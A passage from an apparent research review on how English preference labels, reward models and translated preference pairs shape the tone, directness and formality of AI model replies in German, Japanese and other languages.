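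The responses differed more clearly on one deliberately vague prompt, which asked what to do after "they" had told "us" it would be better not to come. All three German responses asked for clarification, the English ones pointed out the ambiguity and offered to help, and the Italian ones went straight to advice. Baluta, the study's only rater, attributes this to national norms of discourse. Three responses per language are weak evidence for that, and the paper describes the Spanish responses inconsistently, first as resolving the ambiguity without mentioning it and later as including a request for clarification.

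Baluta also reports that some responses read like translations of an English template. The main example is advice on honouring a dead relative, where the Romanian responses left out Orthodox customs such as *parastas*, a memorial service, and *coliva*, a dish of boiled wheat. This is a gap in cultural knowledge, or in the use of it, and is weak evidence about conversational habits. The German answer is more relevant because it ended by asking whether the user was looking for anything in particular for the family. Baluta considers this typically German, but it could equally be the offer of more help that chatbots often end with in English.

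### English speakers or English-trained assistants

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), systems trained mainly on English tend to default to Anglophone directness. This claim fits Persian better than German or Hebrew, whose speakers made requests more directly than English speakers did. It also fits poorly with how models write English. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) found systematic differences between human and model politeness. As *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) summarises the result, models relied too much on hedging and indirectness, even where English speakers preferred to build rapport. Yet human raters consistently preferred the models' responses in open-ended settings.

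People may therefore reward a conversational style they would not use themselves. If so, English preference labels could spread an assistant style that differs from how English speakers talk. A researcher who looked for American conversational habits in a model's Japanese might miss this style, so the model's own English answers are the better baseline.

### Causes other than reward

If a model delivers its verdict on a Japanese letter too bluntly, fixing the problem with preference training would not prove that preference training caused it. Gohari Sadr and colleagues used DPO to raise Llama 3's score on unseen taarof scenarios from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent, but just adding 12 examples to the prompt raised it to 57.6 per cent. Preference pairs can teach the norm, but the model may have lacked it for reasons unrelated to preference training.

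English-heavy pretraining may be one cause of these habits. According to Guo and colleagues, only 8 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, used to train Llama 3.1 were not English. A model trained on little Japanese correspondence may fall back on English patterns even before it is trained on preference data. To test this, developers could give the same English preference data to two models with different pretraining mixes. If only the English-heavy model became blunt in Japanese, the preference labels alone could not explain it. If both did, and both stopped when the preference data changed, the labels would be the likelier cause. The share of each language may not be the only thing that matters in pretraining. The Qwen models come from China, yet they wrote less natural Chinese than Llama 3.1. Guo and colleagues tentatively attribute this to synthetic training text.

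Translated example answers, which models imitate before preference training, could have the same effect. Native examples are scarce outside English. Guo and colleagues found too few to run their experiment in French, since one well-known multilingual collection had only 958 usable French samples. Translation can also get the register wrong. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, notes that systems translating into Japanese are frequently too casual or misapply honorifics. A model that imitates such text will learn the wrong register without any reward. The simplest check is to test the model between this stage and preference training. If it already shows the habit at full strength, the reward is not needed to explain it.

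Developers also steer deployed models with a system prompt, instructions that the user usually does not see. An English prompt with instructions to answer concisely and lead with the conclusion may also shape the model's answers in Japanese. Removing or translating the prompt leaves the trained model unchanged, so any resulting change in tone cannot come from the reward. Won and Hu and Baluta all worked without a system prompt, so it cannot have caused their results.

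The effects of written guidelines for a model's behaviour are harder to separate from those of the reward, because developers may use the guidelines to instruct the people or models that label preference pairs. If so, researchers could test the guidelines' influence by having the same annotators relabel the same responses under different guidelines. If the annotators' preference for blunt verdicts disappeared, it came from the original guidelines rather than their own norms.

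The last candidate is internal processing in English. According to *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), Wendler and colleagues (2024) showed that Llama 2 tends to rely on English internally. The paper also cites work on LLM-jp, a family of models trained on both Japanese and English, whose internal representations lean towards Japanese. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists later studies that also found multilingual models using English internally. In one of them, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences with a logit lens, which shows the word a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. For words that carry much of the meaning, the models first arrived at something close to English and then moved to the target language. Adjustments computed from English text also steered the models more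 effectively than adjustments computed from text in the language of the conversation.

These findings mostly concern what a sentence means, and a model could choose its concepts in English while choosing its politeness level in Japanese. This can be partly tested in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) switches the language of that reasoning by starting it with a short phrase in the desired language. If a Japanese answer became less blunt when the model reasoned in Japanese, the language of its reasoning would affect bluntness independently of the reward, since the model itself had not changed. A negative result would not rule out an influence of English in the hidden layers that Schut and colleagues examined, because written reasoning differs from what happens in those layers.

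English labels may also affect Japanese output through the model's internal English, which would make internal English part of the reward explanation. Researchers could test this by rewarding an arbitrary habit in English only, such as ending every answer with a proverb, and checking whether the model picks it up in Japanese. Neither Japanese norms nor ordinary training text would produce such a habit, so if it appeared, the reward would have to be the cause.

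## What conversational norms do English preference labels contain?

English preference labels consistently favor lists, headings and concrete answers. They differ across datasets on directness, formality and warmth, so a developer who translates English data may import a preference for blunt or gentle responses, depending on the dataset. Even the consistent preferences may not be norms of English conversation, because some could come from how researchers collect labels.

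### How a habit becomes a reward weight

A hypothetical reward model for the draft letter scores responses on only two features: how many real faults a response identifies, and whether it opens with its verdict (1 if it does, 0 if not).

r = w₁ × faults + w₂ × verdict first

Suppose that, of two equally direct responses, annotators choose the one that finds an extra fault 80 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score difference equals the logarithm of the odds, so the weight on an extra fault is w₁ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Suppose also that, when both responses find the same faults, annotators choose the direct one, which opens with the verdict, 60 per cent of the time. The content gives no reason to prefer either, so the weight on directness is w₂ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Opening with the verdict therefore raises the score by about 0.3 times as much as finding an extra fault.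 With these weights, a direct response beats an indirect one 86 per cent of the time, instead of 80, when it finds an extra fault, and 27 per cent of the time, instead of 20, when it misses one.

A reward model can also learn to favour directness when annotators don't care about it. Suppose that in every pair the direct response also finds one more fault, and that annotators, who judge only the faults, choose it 80 per cent of the time. Any weights for directness and for the extra fault that add up to 1.39 fit these labels equally well. If both weights start training at zero, they grow equally and end at 0.69. Given two new responses that find the same faults, the model then predicts that the direct one will win 67 per cent of the time, although the annotators would have no preference. A real reward model is a large network and need not split the weight evenly. It may rely more on whichever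 feature is easier to detect, and a verdict in the first line is easier to spot than a missed fault.

### What annotators choose in English

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, estimated weights of this kind from seven public datasets. They kept only English conversations and left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complex data down into a few recognisable components, to reduce the differences between paired responses to 32 features, rather than choosing the features in advance. About four features were active in any one pair. GPT-5 then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning. The regression controlled for length because longer responses tend to win, and length would otherwise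 have dominated the results.

The table gives some of the effects in percentage points. Each effect is the difference between a response's chance of being preferred when it has more of the feature than its rival and its chance when it has less.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
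| | | Refusing the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators choosing among four responses from one model | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| | | Optimistic framing that omits criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness | Advice without a clarifying question | +7 |
| | | Uncertainty or deflection | −14 |
| PRISM | Ratings of responses from 21 models | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
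| | | Definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Upvotes on people's comments | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| | | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Formatting has the clearest effect. In an otherwise even pair, the bulleted response wins about 74 per cent of the time, a lead of 48 points over the other response, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1. Movva and colleagues found a consistent preference for structured formatting across datasets.

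They also found a consistent preference for direct answers (36 points in Community Alignment). But they count a response as direct if it gives concrete, practical suggestions instead of turning the question into an ethical or philosophical discussion. Both responses to the draft letter list concrete faults, so both would count as direct. The result is therefore little evidence that annotators prefer an openly stated verdict to a softened one.

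The datasets contradict each other on tone. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while in PRISM informality had the largest negative effect of any feature tested. Reddit users preferred a critical stance that emphasised harms, but Community Alignment annotators did not. A reward model trained on the Reddit votes might therefore score the blunt response to the letter higher, while one trained on Community Alignment might score the encouraging response higher, though perhaps a bulleted version of it. Developers often mix datasets, in which case opposite preferences may partly cancel out, or the largest dataset may determine which tone is rewarded.

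On average, these features recovered 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over chance, but the figure was 93 per cent for LMArena and only 30 per cent for HH-RLHF. The effects are also correlations, so a bulleted response may win because it is better organised or more specific. Even then, a reward model can learn to favour bullets, as in the second letter example.

### What reward models learn from the labels

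Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined reward models trained on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. They then averaged the probability that the model gave to the human choice, separately for the runs that included the pair and the runs that left it out. The difference between the two averages, called counterfactual memorisation, measures how much better the model does on a pair because it was trained on that pair. The average for unseen pairs is more useful for studying stylistic weights, because it reflects preferences that the model applies to new text.

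The researchers scored every response on 84 features, mostly with automatic classifiers, and trained a second network to predict the reward model's performance from how chosen and rejected responses differed on those features. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. If a reward model favours polite text, it will do better on unseen pairs in which annotators chose the politer response. A positive effect therefore suggests that the model favours the feature, and a negative effect that the model penalises it.

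| Feature | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Appreciation | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Opinion | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Impoliteness | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Caring | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Hedging | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Indirectness | +0.04 | −0.05 |

General politeness had an effect of +0.10 in Community Alignment. Only the signs of the effects are safe to compare across all the rows, because a language model judged hedging and indirectness as yes or no, while the other rows use standardised classifier scores.

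Indirectness and opinion each have opposite signs in the two datasets, which agrees with the conflicts that Movva and colleagues found and counts against a single English norm of directness. Caring, the nearest of these measures to warmth, has almost no effect. Appreciation is the only feature in the table with a clear effect in the same direction in both datasets. The softened response to the letter opens by acknowledging the writer's effort, and if the classifier counts that as appreciation, that opening would count slightly against the response in both datasets. General politeness still helps in Community Alignment, so a reward model can favour polite wording and also penalise a particular polite gesture.

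The result for apology is harder to interpret, because the penalty in PRISM may partly reflect a dislike of refusals. The classifier used only the first sentence of each response, and chatbots often open with "I'm sorry" when they refuse. PRISM contains refusals, and the effect of apology disappears in Community Alignment, where almost no pairs differed in whether the model refused. The analysis included refusal as a separate feature, but it can't fully separate two features that usually occur together. The distinction matters for Japanese because a reward model that had learned to penalise apologetic openings might also penalise an apology that a Japanese reader expects.

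All these effects are small. In PRISM, the politeness features together changed the prediction by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity and 0.44 for which models wrote the two responses. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters and agreed with the annotators just 63 per cent of the time in PRISM and 69 per cent in Community Alignment. Repeating the PRISM analysis with a model three times the size gave similar results.

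Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models mostly memorised pairs in which annotators had strongly preferred one response. Ideally, a reward model would apply general rules to these easy comparisons and memorise the difficult exceptions. On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request, even where these were poor guides. Two letters that differ only in manner would often be hard to choose between, and in such cases these cues can determine which scores higher.

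### Whose preferences are these?

English labels do not necessarily come from native English speakers. PRISM recruited 1,396 people in 38 countries, and native speakers supplied only 59 per cent of the preference pairs that Verhoeven and colleagues analysed. In the English part of Community Alignment, 56 per cent of annotators lived in India and 44 per cent in the United States. LILT's description of English feedback as a record of American business culture fits neither dataset well. However, both projects deliberately recruited diverse annotators, who are probably not typical of those who labelled other English data.

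Annotators within one dataset also disagree. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, against the strong overall trend. This preference varied significantly with age, gender and education, but not with country. Annotators' preferences did vary significantly by country on whether a requested text should be plain prose or follow an outline or formal letter template. That looks more like a difference in letter-writing conventions, and it appeared even though everyone was working in English.

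If a company's written guidelines tell annotators to reward concise answers, a positive weight for brevity reflects the company's norm and not necessarily the annotators' own. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, which sets the topic but not the manner of a good answer. Where guidelines don't mention tone, the labels reflect whatever annotators notice and care about. HelpSteer3 required annotators to justify each choice in writing, which may also give more weight to qualities that are easy to describe, since "well organised" is easier to put into words than "slightly cold".

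GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so any stylistic weights in the dataset reflect the model's preferences rather than those of a community of speakers. GPT-4's preferences may derive partly from human feedback, but a model can exaggerate human preferences. Suppose GPT-4 correctly estimated that 60 per cent of English speakers would prefer the direct response to the letter, and always chose the response it expected most of them to prefer. Every label would then favour directness, and the fitted weight would rise far above the 0.41 that the human choices imply. Researchers could measure this exaggeration by having English speakers relabel a sample of the same pairs and comparing the two sets of weights.

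### Norm or artefact?

A conversational norm exists outside the dataset, while an artefact is a pattern that comes from how researchers built the dataset. A reward model can learn either, because both help it predict the labels.

Some patterns in these datasets are almost certainly artefacts. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The annotators' politics do not suggest hostility to the subject, since 75 per cent placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model might still penalise sustainability where it is relevant. Verhoeven and colleagues found another artefact in the same data. Their models performed differently on pairs from the least educated annotators, but the clearest difference between this group and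 the others was that nearly all its members had joined in a second round of recruitment. In PRISM, the models learned to recognise and favour the styles of particular chatbots.

The responses that annotators compare also limit which norms the labels can contain. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and vary in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's come from a single model prompted to express diverse values, so they vary more in content than in style. A weak effect of style may therefore mean that the responses differed little in style, not that annotators were indifferent to it.

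The preference for bullets could be a conversational norm or an artefact of comparing responses. Annotators read several responses side by side, and a list is easier to scan than a paragraph. One Community Alignment annotator preferred a bike tour itinerary because its list format made the route easier to read, which is a matter of convenience rather than manners. Few English speakers would use headings and bold type to answer a friend's question. LMArena users show the same preference, even though they are asking a chatbot for help and not completing an assigned rating task. But they also compare two responses, so their votes do not show what they would want from a single answer. Bullets may also be a norm that English speakers have learned from using chatbots and apply only to them.

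Researchers can separate style from content by changing only the style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses with more of a feature such as jargon or vagueness. A second rewrite then reduced that feature and, for vagueness, kept the length about the same. For the letter, a researcher could put identical criticisms in bullets and in prose and ask people which they preferred. A preference for bullets could not come from better criticism, although it could still come from seeing the two versions side by side. To test that, the researcher could give each person just one version and ask how well it suited the request.

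Testing whether the preference for bullets is specifically English requires comparing ratings across languages under the same conditions. If Japanese speakers also preferred bullets when rating responses originally written in Japanese side by side, the more likely source would be the rating task or a taste common to both groups. It would then be wrong to call the preference an English norm, and replacing English annotators with Japanese ones would not remove it.

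## What happens to tone and structure when preference pairs are translated?

Translation preserves the structure of a response better than its tone, so the labels on translated pairs still reward English habits of order and layout. English lacks polite pronouns and verb endings, so the labels carry no information about them unless the translator happens to use different ones in the two responses. Some polite wording survives translation, and the rest becomes more neutral.

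### Order, layout and explicit criticism

If a developer translates the two responses to the draft letter into German, the direct one still opens with its verdict, *Der Brief ist noch nicht fertig* ("The letter is not ready yet"), and uses bullets, while the softened one stays in prose. The German versions may be longer than the English ones, but both grow by a similar factor, so the longer response usually stays longer. Every structural feature that English annotators could have rewarded still differs between the two texts. A German reward model should therefore put almost the same weight on bullets as in Community Alignment, where it was about 1.

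This is an inference from how translation works, and translation software sometimes damages structure. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) describes preference pairs for training a translation model, of which 20 per cent targeted formatting and 3 per cent targeted truncated output. Truncation could remove the closing offer of help or the extra length that annotators had rewarded. Automatic checks of structure catch some of these errors, but they can't detect a change of tone. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), for example, describes checking that each translated test question has the expected fields and the right number of answers in the right order.

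Translators are more likely to lose the softening around a criticism than the criticism itself, because omitting the criticism would change the content. For example, "You might want to reconsider the opening" can become *Sie sollten den Anfang überdenken* ("You should reconsider the opening"), which makes the same criticism more forcefully. If the other response in the pair was blunter, the two would now differ less in directness, but the pair would keep its preference label.

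### A choice that English does not make

The German sentence above also contains *Sie*, which the English did not call for. What a reward model learns from that choice depends on how the translator makes it. The calculations below are reasoning from the Bradley-Terry formula, and no study has tested them on real translated pairs. They add a third feature to the hypothetical reward model for the draft letter, with a value of 1 if the response addresses the user as *Sie* and 0 if it uses *du*:

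r = w₁ × faults + w₂ × verdict first + w₃ × Sie

Suppose both responses find the same faults and the translator uses *Sie* in both. The difference between their scores is

r(direct) − r(softened) = w₁ × 0 + w₂ × 1 + w₃ × (1 − 1) = w₂

With w₂ at 0.41, the model predicts that annotators will choose the direct response 60 per cent of the time, whether w₃ is 2, 0 or −2. Training can't correct w₃ either, because each step changes a weight in proportion to

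(1 − P) × (feature in the chosen response − feature in the rejected response)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. For *Sie* the second factor is zero, so w₃ keeps its starting value. What a real reward model learns about other features may shift its scores for *du* and *Sie* as a side effect, but the labels do not determine in which direction.

The same holds if the translator varies the pronoun by topic, with *Sie* for tax questions and *du* for video games. The formula only compares two responses to the same prompt, and both use the same pronoun, so the difference in formality is still zero in every pair. The reward model is trained on thousands of formal tax answers without learning that formality was right for them.

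If the translator chooses pronouns at random, the effect is worse. The pronouns then differ in half the pairs, and in those pairs the chosen response has *Sie* as often as *du*. Training therefore pulls w₃ towards zero, as if register did not matter. A language model that started with a sensible preference for *Sie* in a bank's letters could lose it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models did use honorifics erratically in Hindi and Bengali translations when the text did not name the person described.

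The translator's choice of pronoun may also vary with the quality of the response. Suppose well-organised English reads as more formal, so the translator uses *Sie* in 70 per cent of chosen responses and 50 per cent of rejected ones. If the choices are otherwise independent, 35 per cent of pairs have *Sie* only in the chosen response (0.7 × 0.5) and 15 per cent have it only in the rejected one (0.3 × 0.5). A reward model with no other signal of quality would fit a weight of ln(0.35 / 0.15) = 0.85, about twice the weight on opening with the verdict. A model that could detect the faults directly would give the pronoun a smaller weight. In both cases the preference for *Sie* would come from the translator, since no annotator saw the word. If the translator instead used *du* for the warmer responses and annotators liked warmth, the model would learn to prefer *du*.

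Layout can create a similar link. German instructions in a list often use a bare infinitive, such as *Zweiten Absatz streichen* ("Delete second paragraph"), which needs no pronoun, while advice in prose usually has to address the reader. Suppose no bulleted response in the data has a pronoun, every prose response has *Sie*, and annotators choose the bullets 74 per cent of the time, as in Community Alignment. As with directness and the extra fault earlier, training would split the effect equally, giving +0.52 for bullets and −0.52 for *Sie*. If two prose responses differed only in whether they contained *Sie*, the model would then prefer the one without it 63 per cent of the time. In Japanese, where a bullet can end on a noun without a polite verb ending, an English preference for lists could become a penalty on polite endings.

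### How much politeness gets through

Unlike polite pronouns, polite wording exists in English, so researchers can compare it before and after translation. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, did this with three collections of online text that native speakers had rated. The politeness collection contains exchanges between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The other two cover formality and intimacy (whether a text sounds like a message between strangers or close acquaintances).

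For each style and language, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the native ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The English sentence "This has already been debated to death", for example, has a politeness of 0.02, and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" has 0.47. They translated each text, scored the translation with the target language's model, and calculated the correlation between the scores before and after translation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the texts most polite to readers of the original are also the most polite to readers of the translation.

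Google Translate did best of the six systems tested, with an average correlation of 0.58 between the original's score and the translation's. At that level, the original's score accounts for about a third of the variation in the translation's. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model were close behind, and two smaller models did much worse. Results were worst for translation into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Even a perfect translator would not have reached a correlation of 1, because the scoring models make errors of their own. Their politeness scores were typically off by about 0.16, which is large on this scale.

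Translations were also more neutral than native text. The table gives the standard deviation of politeness scores, a measure of how widely they spread.

| Language | Written by native speakers | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Very rude and very polite texts were rarer among the translations than among texts by native speakers. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because people rated the native texts while a model rated the translations, and such models tend to give less extreme scores than people do. English editors may also differ from Japanese editors in how much their politeness varies.

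The narrowing could either strengthen or weaken a reward model's preference for bluntness. Suppose English annotators choose the blunter of two responses 60 per cent of the time when the responses differ by 0.30 in politeness. The weight on bluntness is then the log-odds of that choice, 0.405, divided by 0.30, or 1.35 per unit. If translation into Japanese shrinks every difference by the proportion in the table, 0.30 becomes 0.135 but the labels stay the same, so the fitted weight rises to 3. Given two responses by Japanese writers that differ by the original 0.30, the model would prefer the blunter one 71 per cent of the time. A uniform loss of politeness would therefore exaggerate the English preference. A random loss would weaken it, because the labels would often no longer match the politeness of the translated text. The low correlations suggest that much of the loss is irregular.

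### Translating with native examples

To reduce the loss, Havaldar and colleagues developed RASTA, a method that shows the translator how native speakers express the same degree of a style. It represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning and style near each other. For translation from English into Japanese, RASTA compares the average embedding of polite Japanese texts with that of Japanese translations of polite English texts. The difference measures how translated politeness differs from native politeness. RASTA shifts a new text's embedding by that difference, finds the five nearest texts by Japanese writers, and adds them to the translation prompt along with the original's politeness score.

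The next table gives GPT-4's correlations under a plain request to translate, a detailed instruction to preserve the style, and RASTA.

| Style | Plain request | Instruction | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, all languages | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Politeness, into Japanese | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

RASTA also widened the spread of politeness in GPT-4's translations, from 0.10 to 0.13 in Japanese and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Chinese. The same models scored both sets of translations, so at least this part of the original narrowing came from the translator.

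The correlations are somewhat biased towards RASTA, because its examples come from the same rated texts that the scoring models were trained on. Human judgements are a more independent test. Three bilingual raters for each language pair compared RASTA's translations with those from the detailed instruction. They preferred RASTA's in 61 per cent of cases for politeness and 63 per cent for formality. These majorities are modest, the sample was 90 texts per style, and the raters agreed with each other only weakly.

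The method also sometimes led Llama to copy information from the examples into its translations, and an automatic quality score for its formality translations fell from 92.7 to 73.1. In a preference pair, an invented fact in the chosen response could make it worse than the rejected one.

Translation that perfectly preserved politeness would also preserve the English preference. RASTA aims to make a text as polite to a Japanese reader as the original was to an English one. If English annotators preferred moderately polite criticism, the translated pairs would reward criticism that Japanese readers find moderately polite, even if those readers might prefer more politeness. The method would still prevent a cruder error, in which a polite English response becomes rude in Japanese but keeps its "chosen" label. In an example from the paper, an American student politely addresses a professor by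 first name, and a Japanese reader finds the translated message slightly impolite.

### Formality in newer systems

GPT-4 and the other systems in that study are old, and newer ones follow instructions about formality well. Without instructions, how formal their translations are depends heavily on the kind of text. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had Google's Gemma-3-27B translate English sentences from three sources without specifying a register. The table gives the percentage of formal translations among those with a recognisable marker of formality.

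| Target language | Online chat | Telephone conversation | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.6 | 9.9 | 78.0 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 6.2 | 56.3 |
| French | 65.8 | 59.7 | 95.3 |
| Japanese | 36.8 | 26.7 | 69.9 |

Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, so a translator like this would probably use the same pronoun in both most of the time. But the model evidently also responds to cues in the text. If a warm response to the letter reads like chat and a blunt one like customer service, it may use *du* in the first and *Sie* in the second.

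When Merx and colleagues named the register they wanted, Gemma used it in 95 per cent of the translations that could be scored. When they described the situation instead, the figure was 93 per cent, but only after they had replaced one scenario, a public forum discussion between two people who had just met. They had expected this scenario to produce formal translations, and it did in 89.8 per cent of Hindi cases and 72.3 per cent of Japanese ones, but in only 7.4 per cent of German ones. They interpret this as the model applying each language's own conventions for addressing strangers online. A developer can therefore get a plausible register by describing who is talking to whom.

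*North Small Translate* (2026) reports that human evaluators found an early version of Cohere's translation model handled tone, formality and idioms poorly. The developers collected text in eight languages that mark formality, including Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and labelled how formal each sample was. They translated the samples into English and trained the model to recover the original from the English text and the formality label. The label was necessary because the English text often does not show which form the writer used.

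Current systems still translate tone less well than meaning. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten translation set-ups, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. A language model checked each translation against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Every system did best on meaning, worse on intent and tone, and worst on social matters such as register and honorifics. On difficult dialogues, a detailed brief with cultural background raised the share of criteria met in Korean from 32.1 to 52.4 per cent. None of the language pairs included English, so the study does not measure what happens to English preference data. The judge was also least reliable on the social criteria, as measured by agreement with human annotators.

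### Quality checks that miss tone

Developers often filter translated data with automatic quality scores, which mostly measure whether the meaning is intact. Havaldar and colleagues found that two widely used scores, GEMBA and COMETKiwi, correlated strongly with each other, but their correlations with the researchers' measure of style were negative or statistically insignificant. A filter based on such scores could therefore keep translations with the wrong tone. Haznitrama and Oh give an example in which Google Translate's Korean version of an Indonesian line was in the top quarter by COMETKiwi, but met only 2 of 23 criteria and was too cold for the scene.

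Some scores even fall when the tone improves. When Merx and colleagues told the model about audience and purpose, a language-model judge rated its translations as better suited to them, but scores from a version of COMET fell in all five languages studied closely. The two measures disagreed most on conversation and social media. A developer who kept only the translations with the highest COMET scores could therefore discard the ones with the most suitable register.

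Human reviewers can also miss problems with tone if they check only meaning. In Merx and colleagues' study, a native-speaking annotator gave a Khmer translation 100 out of 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a check for preservation of meaning in Arabic and English preference data, in which reviewers examined 50 translated samples from each contributing group.

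### One response at a time or the whole pair

Translators can also weaken a label by improving the rejected response. Yang's *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo* describes this problem at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, which was translating RewardBench-2, an English test set for reward models. At first, a language model translated the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response in separate requests. The Japanese was fluent, but when the model translated a rejected response alone, it tended to correct the faults that had made that response worse. It was also inconsistent, translating "bastard" in "bastard princess" as "selfish" in one place and as a transliteration of "buster" in another.

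Yang then had the model translate each item in a single request. Five reward models, none trained on either translation, all scored higher on the new version, by about three points on average. They picked the chosen response more often, as expected if the new version better preserved the original difference in quality. Yang did not train reward models on the two versions, so the effect on training is an inference. If the request revealed which response was chosen, the model might have made the rejected one worse than it was in English, which would also raise the scores. Hiding the labels and shuffling the two responses would rule this out.

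Other work on translation makes Yang's account plausible. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) cites several studies in which language models corrected slang, spelling and other non-standard features without being asked. LMArena users strongly preferred informal responses, so a translator that standardises slang would remove part of the tone they were rewarding.

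For multiple-choice tests, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, also recommend translating questions and answers together, after finding grammatical mismatches in tests whose developers had translated the two separately. They warn that in languages whose adjectives mark gender, a translated adjective's ending can reveal the correct answer. A pronoun that appears mostly in chosen responses would give a reward model the same kind of accidental clue.

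Preserving more of the difference between two responses in translation also helps training. *X-ALMA* (2024), a paper on preference training for translation models, points out that when two responses are nearly alike, their rewards are nearly equal and the model has little to learn from them. A softened response and a blunt one would become such a pair if translation made both neutral.

Whole-item translation probably has the opposite effect, removing any difference in register between the two responses, because a translator that sees both and keeps its terms consistent is also likely to keep its pronouns consistent. That removes accidental preferences for *du* or *Sie*, but it leaves the reward model with no evidence about which is right. To supply that evidence, a developer would have to put the same response into both registers and ask German speakers which suits the situation.

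## How do reward models trained on English or translated labels judge other languages?

Reward models trained on English preferences usually pick the better response in other languages too, and training them on translated pairs instead improves them only a little. However, most of the tests are translated from English and keep the English labels, so a model can score well by applying English norms everywhere. Tests with independent labels mostly measure general quality, fluency or conduct, and provide little evidence about tone.

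### The case for transfer

Wu and colleagues avoided translated labels by using ratings that people had given in each language, covering English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese for summarisation, and English, Spanish and Russian for dialogue. They trained a reward model on each language's ratings and used it to guide a policy's output in another language. For some language pairs, native or advanced speakers compared the results with those of the same policy without preference training. In the most successful case, the speakers preferred the guided version more than 70 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

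A reward model trained on another language's ratings sometimes did better than one trained on the target language's own. Wu and colleagues suggest that reward models learn accidental associations with particular words, which do less harm when the model judges a language where those words rarely occur. To test this, they tried to predict each summarisation model's scores from only the words in a text. The words explained 65 per cent of the variation in scores when a model judged the language it was trained on and 63 per cent when it judged another, a small difference in the expected direction.

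If this explanation is right, a reward model that relies less on particular words and forms in a foreign language may judge general quality better but overlook formality, which is signaled by words and forms such as German *Sie* and the polite Japanese ending *-masu*.

The human evaluation doesn't show whether the tone was right either. Bluntness hardly matters in a summary, and in dialogue an English-trained reward model could beat the unguided policy by choosing more accurate answers, regardless of tone.

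Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared reward models trained on English preference data with ones trained on translations of it. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version from each of two 3-billion-parameter base models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They tested the reward models on a translation of RewardBench, an English benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

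The English-trained models' averages were 2.6 to 6.0 points higher in all eight comparisons. The table shows how many points English training gained or lost in each category, with Llama first and Qwen second.

| Test language | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 / +2.0 | +2.0 / −0.2 | +1.3 / +3.5 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +7.6 / +6.1 | +6.8 / +0.4 | +0.2 / +2.7 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
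| Korean | +0.2 / +2.3 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +3.4 / +4.5 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
| Chinese | −14.0 / −11.1 | +4.1 / +3.1 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

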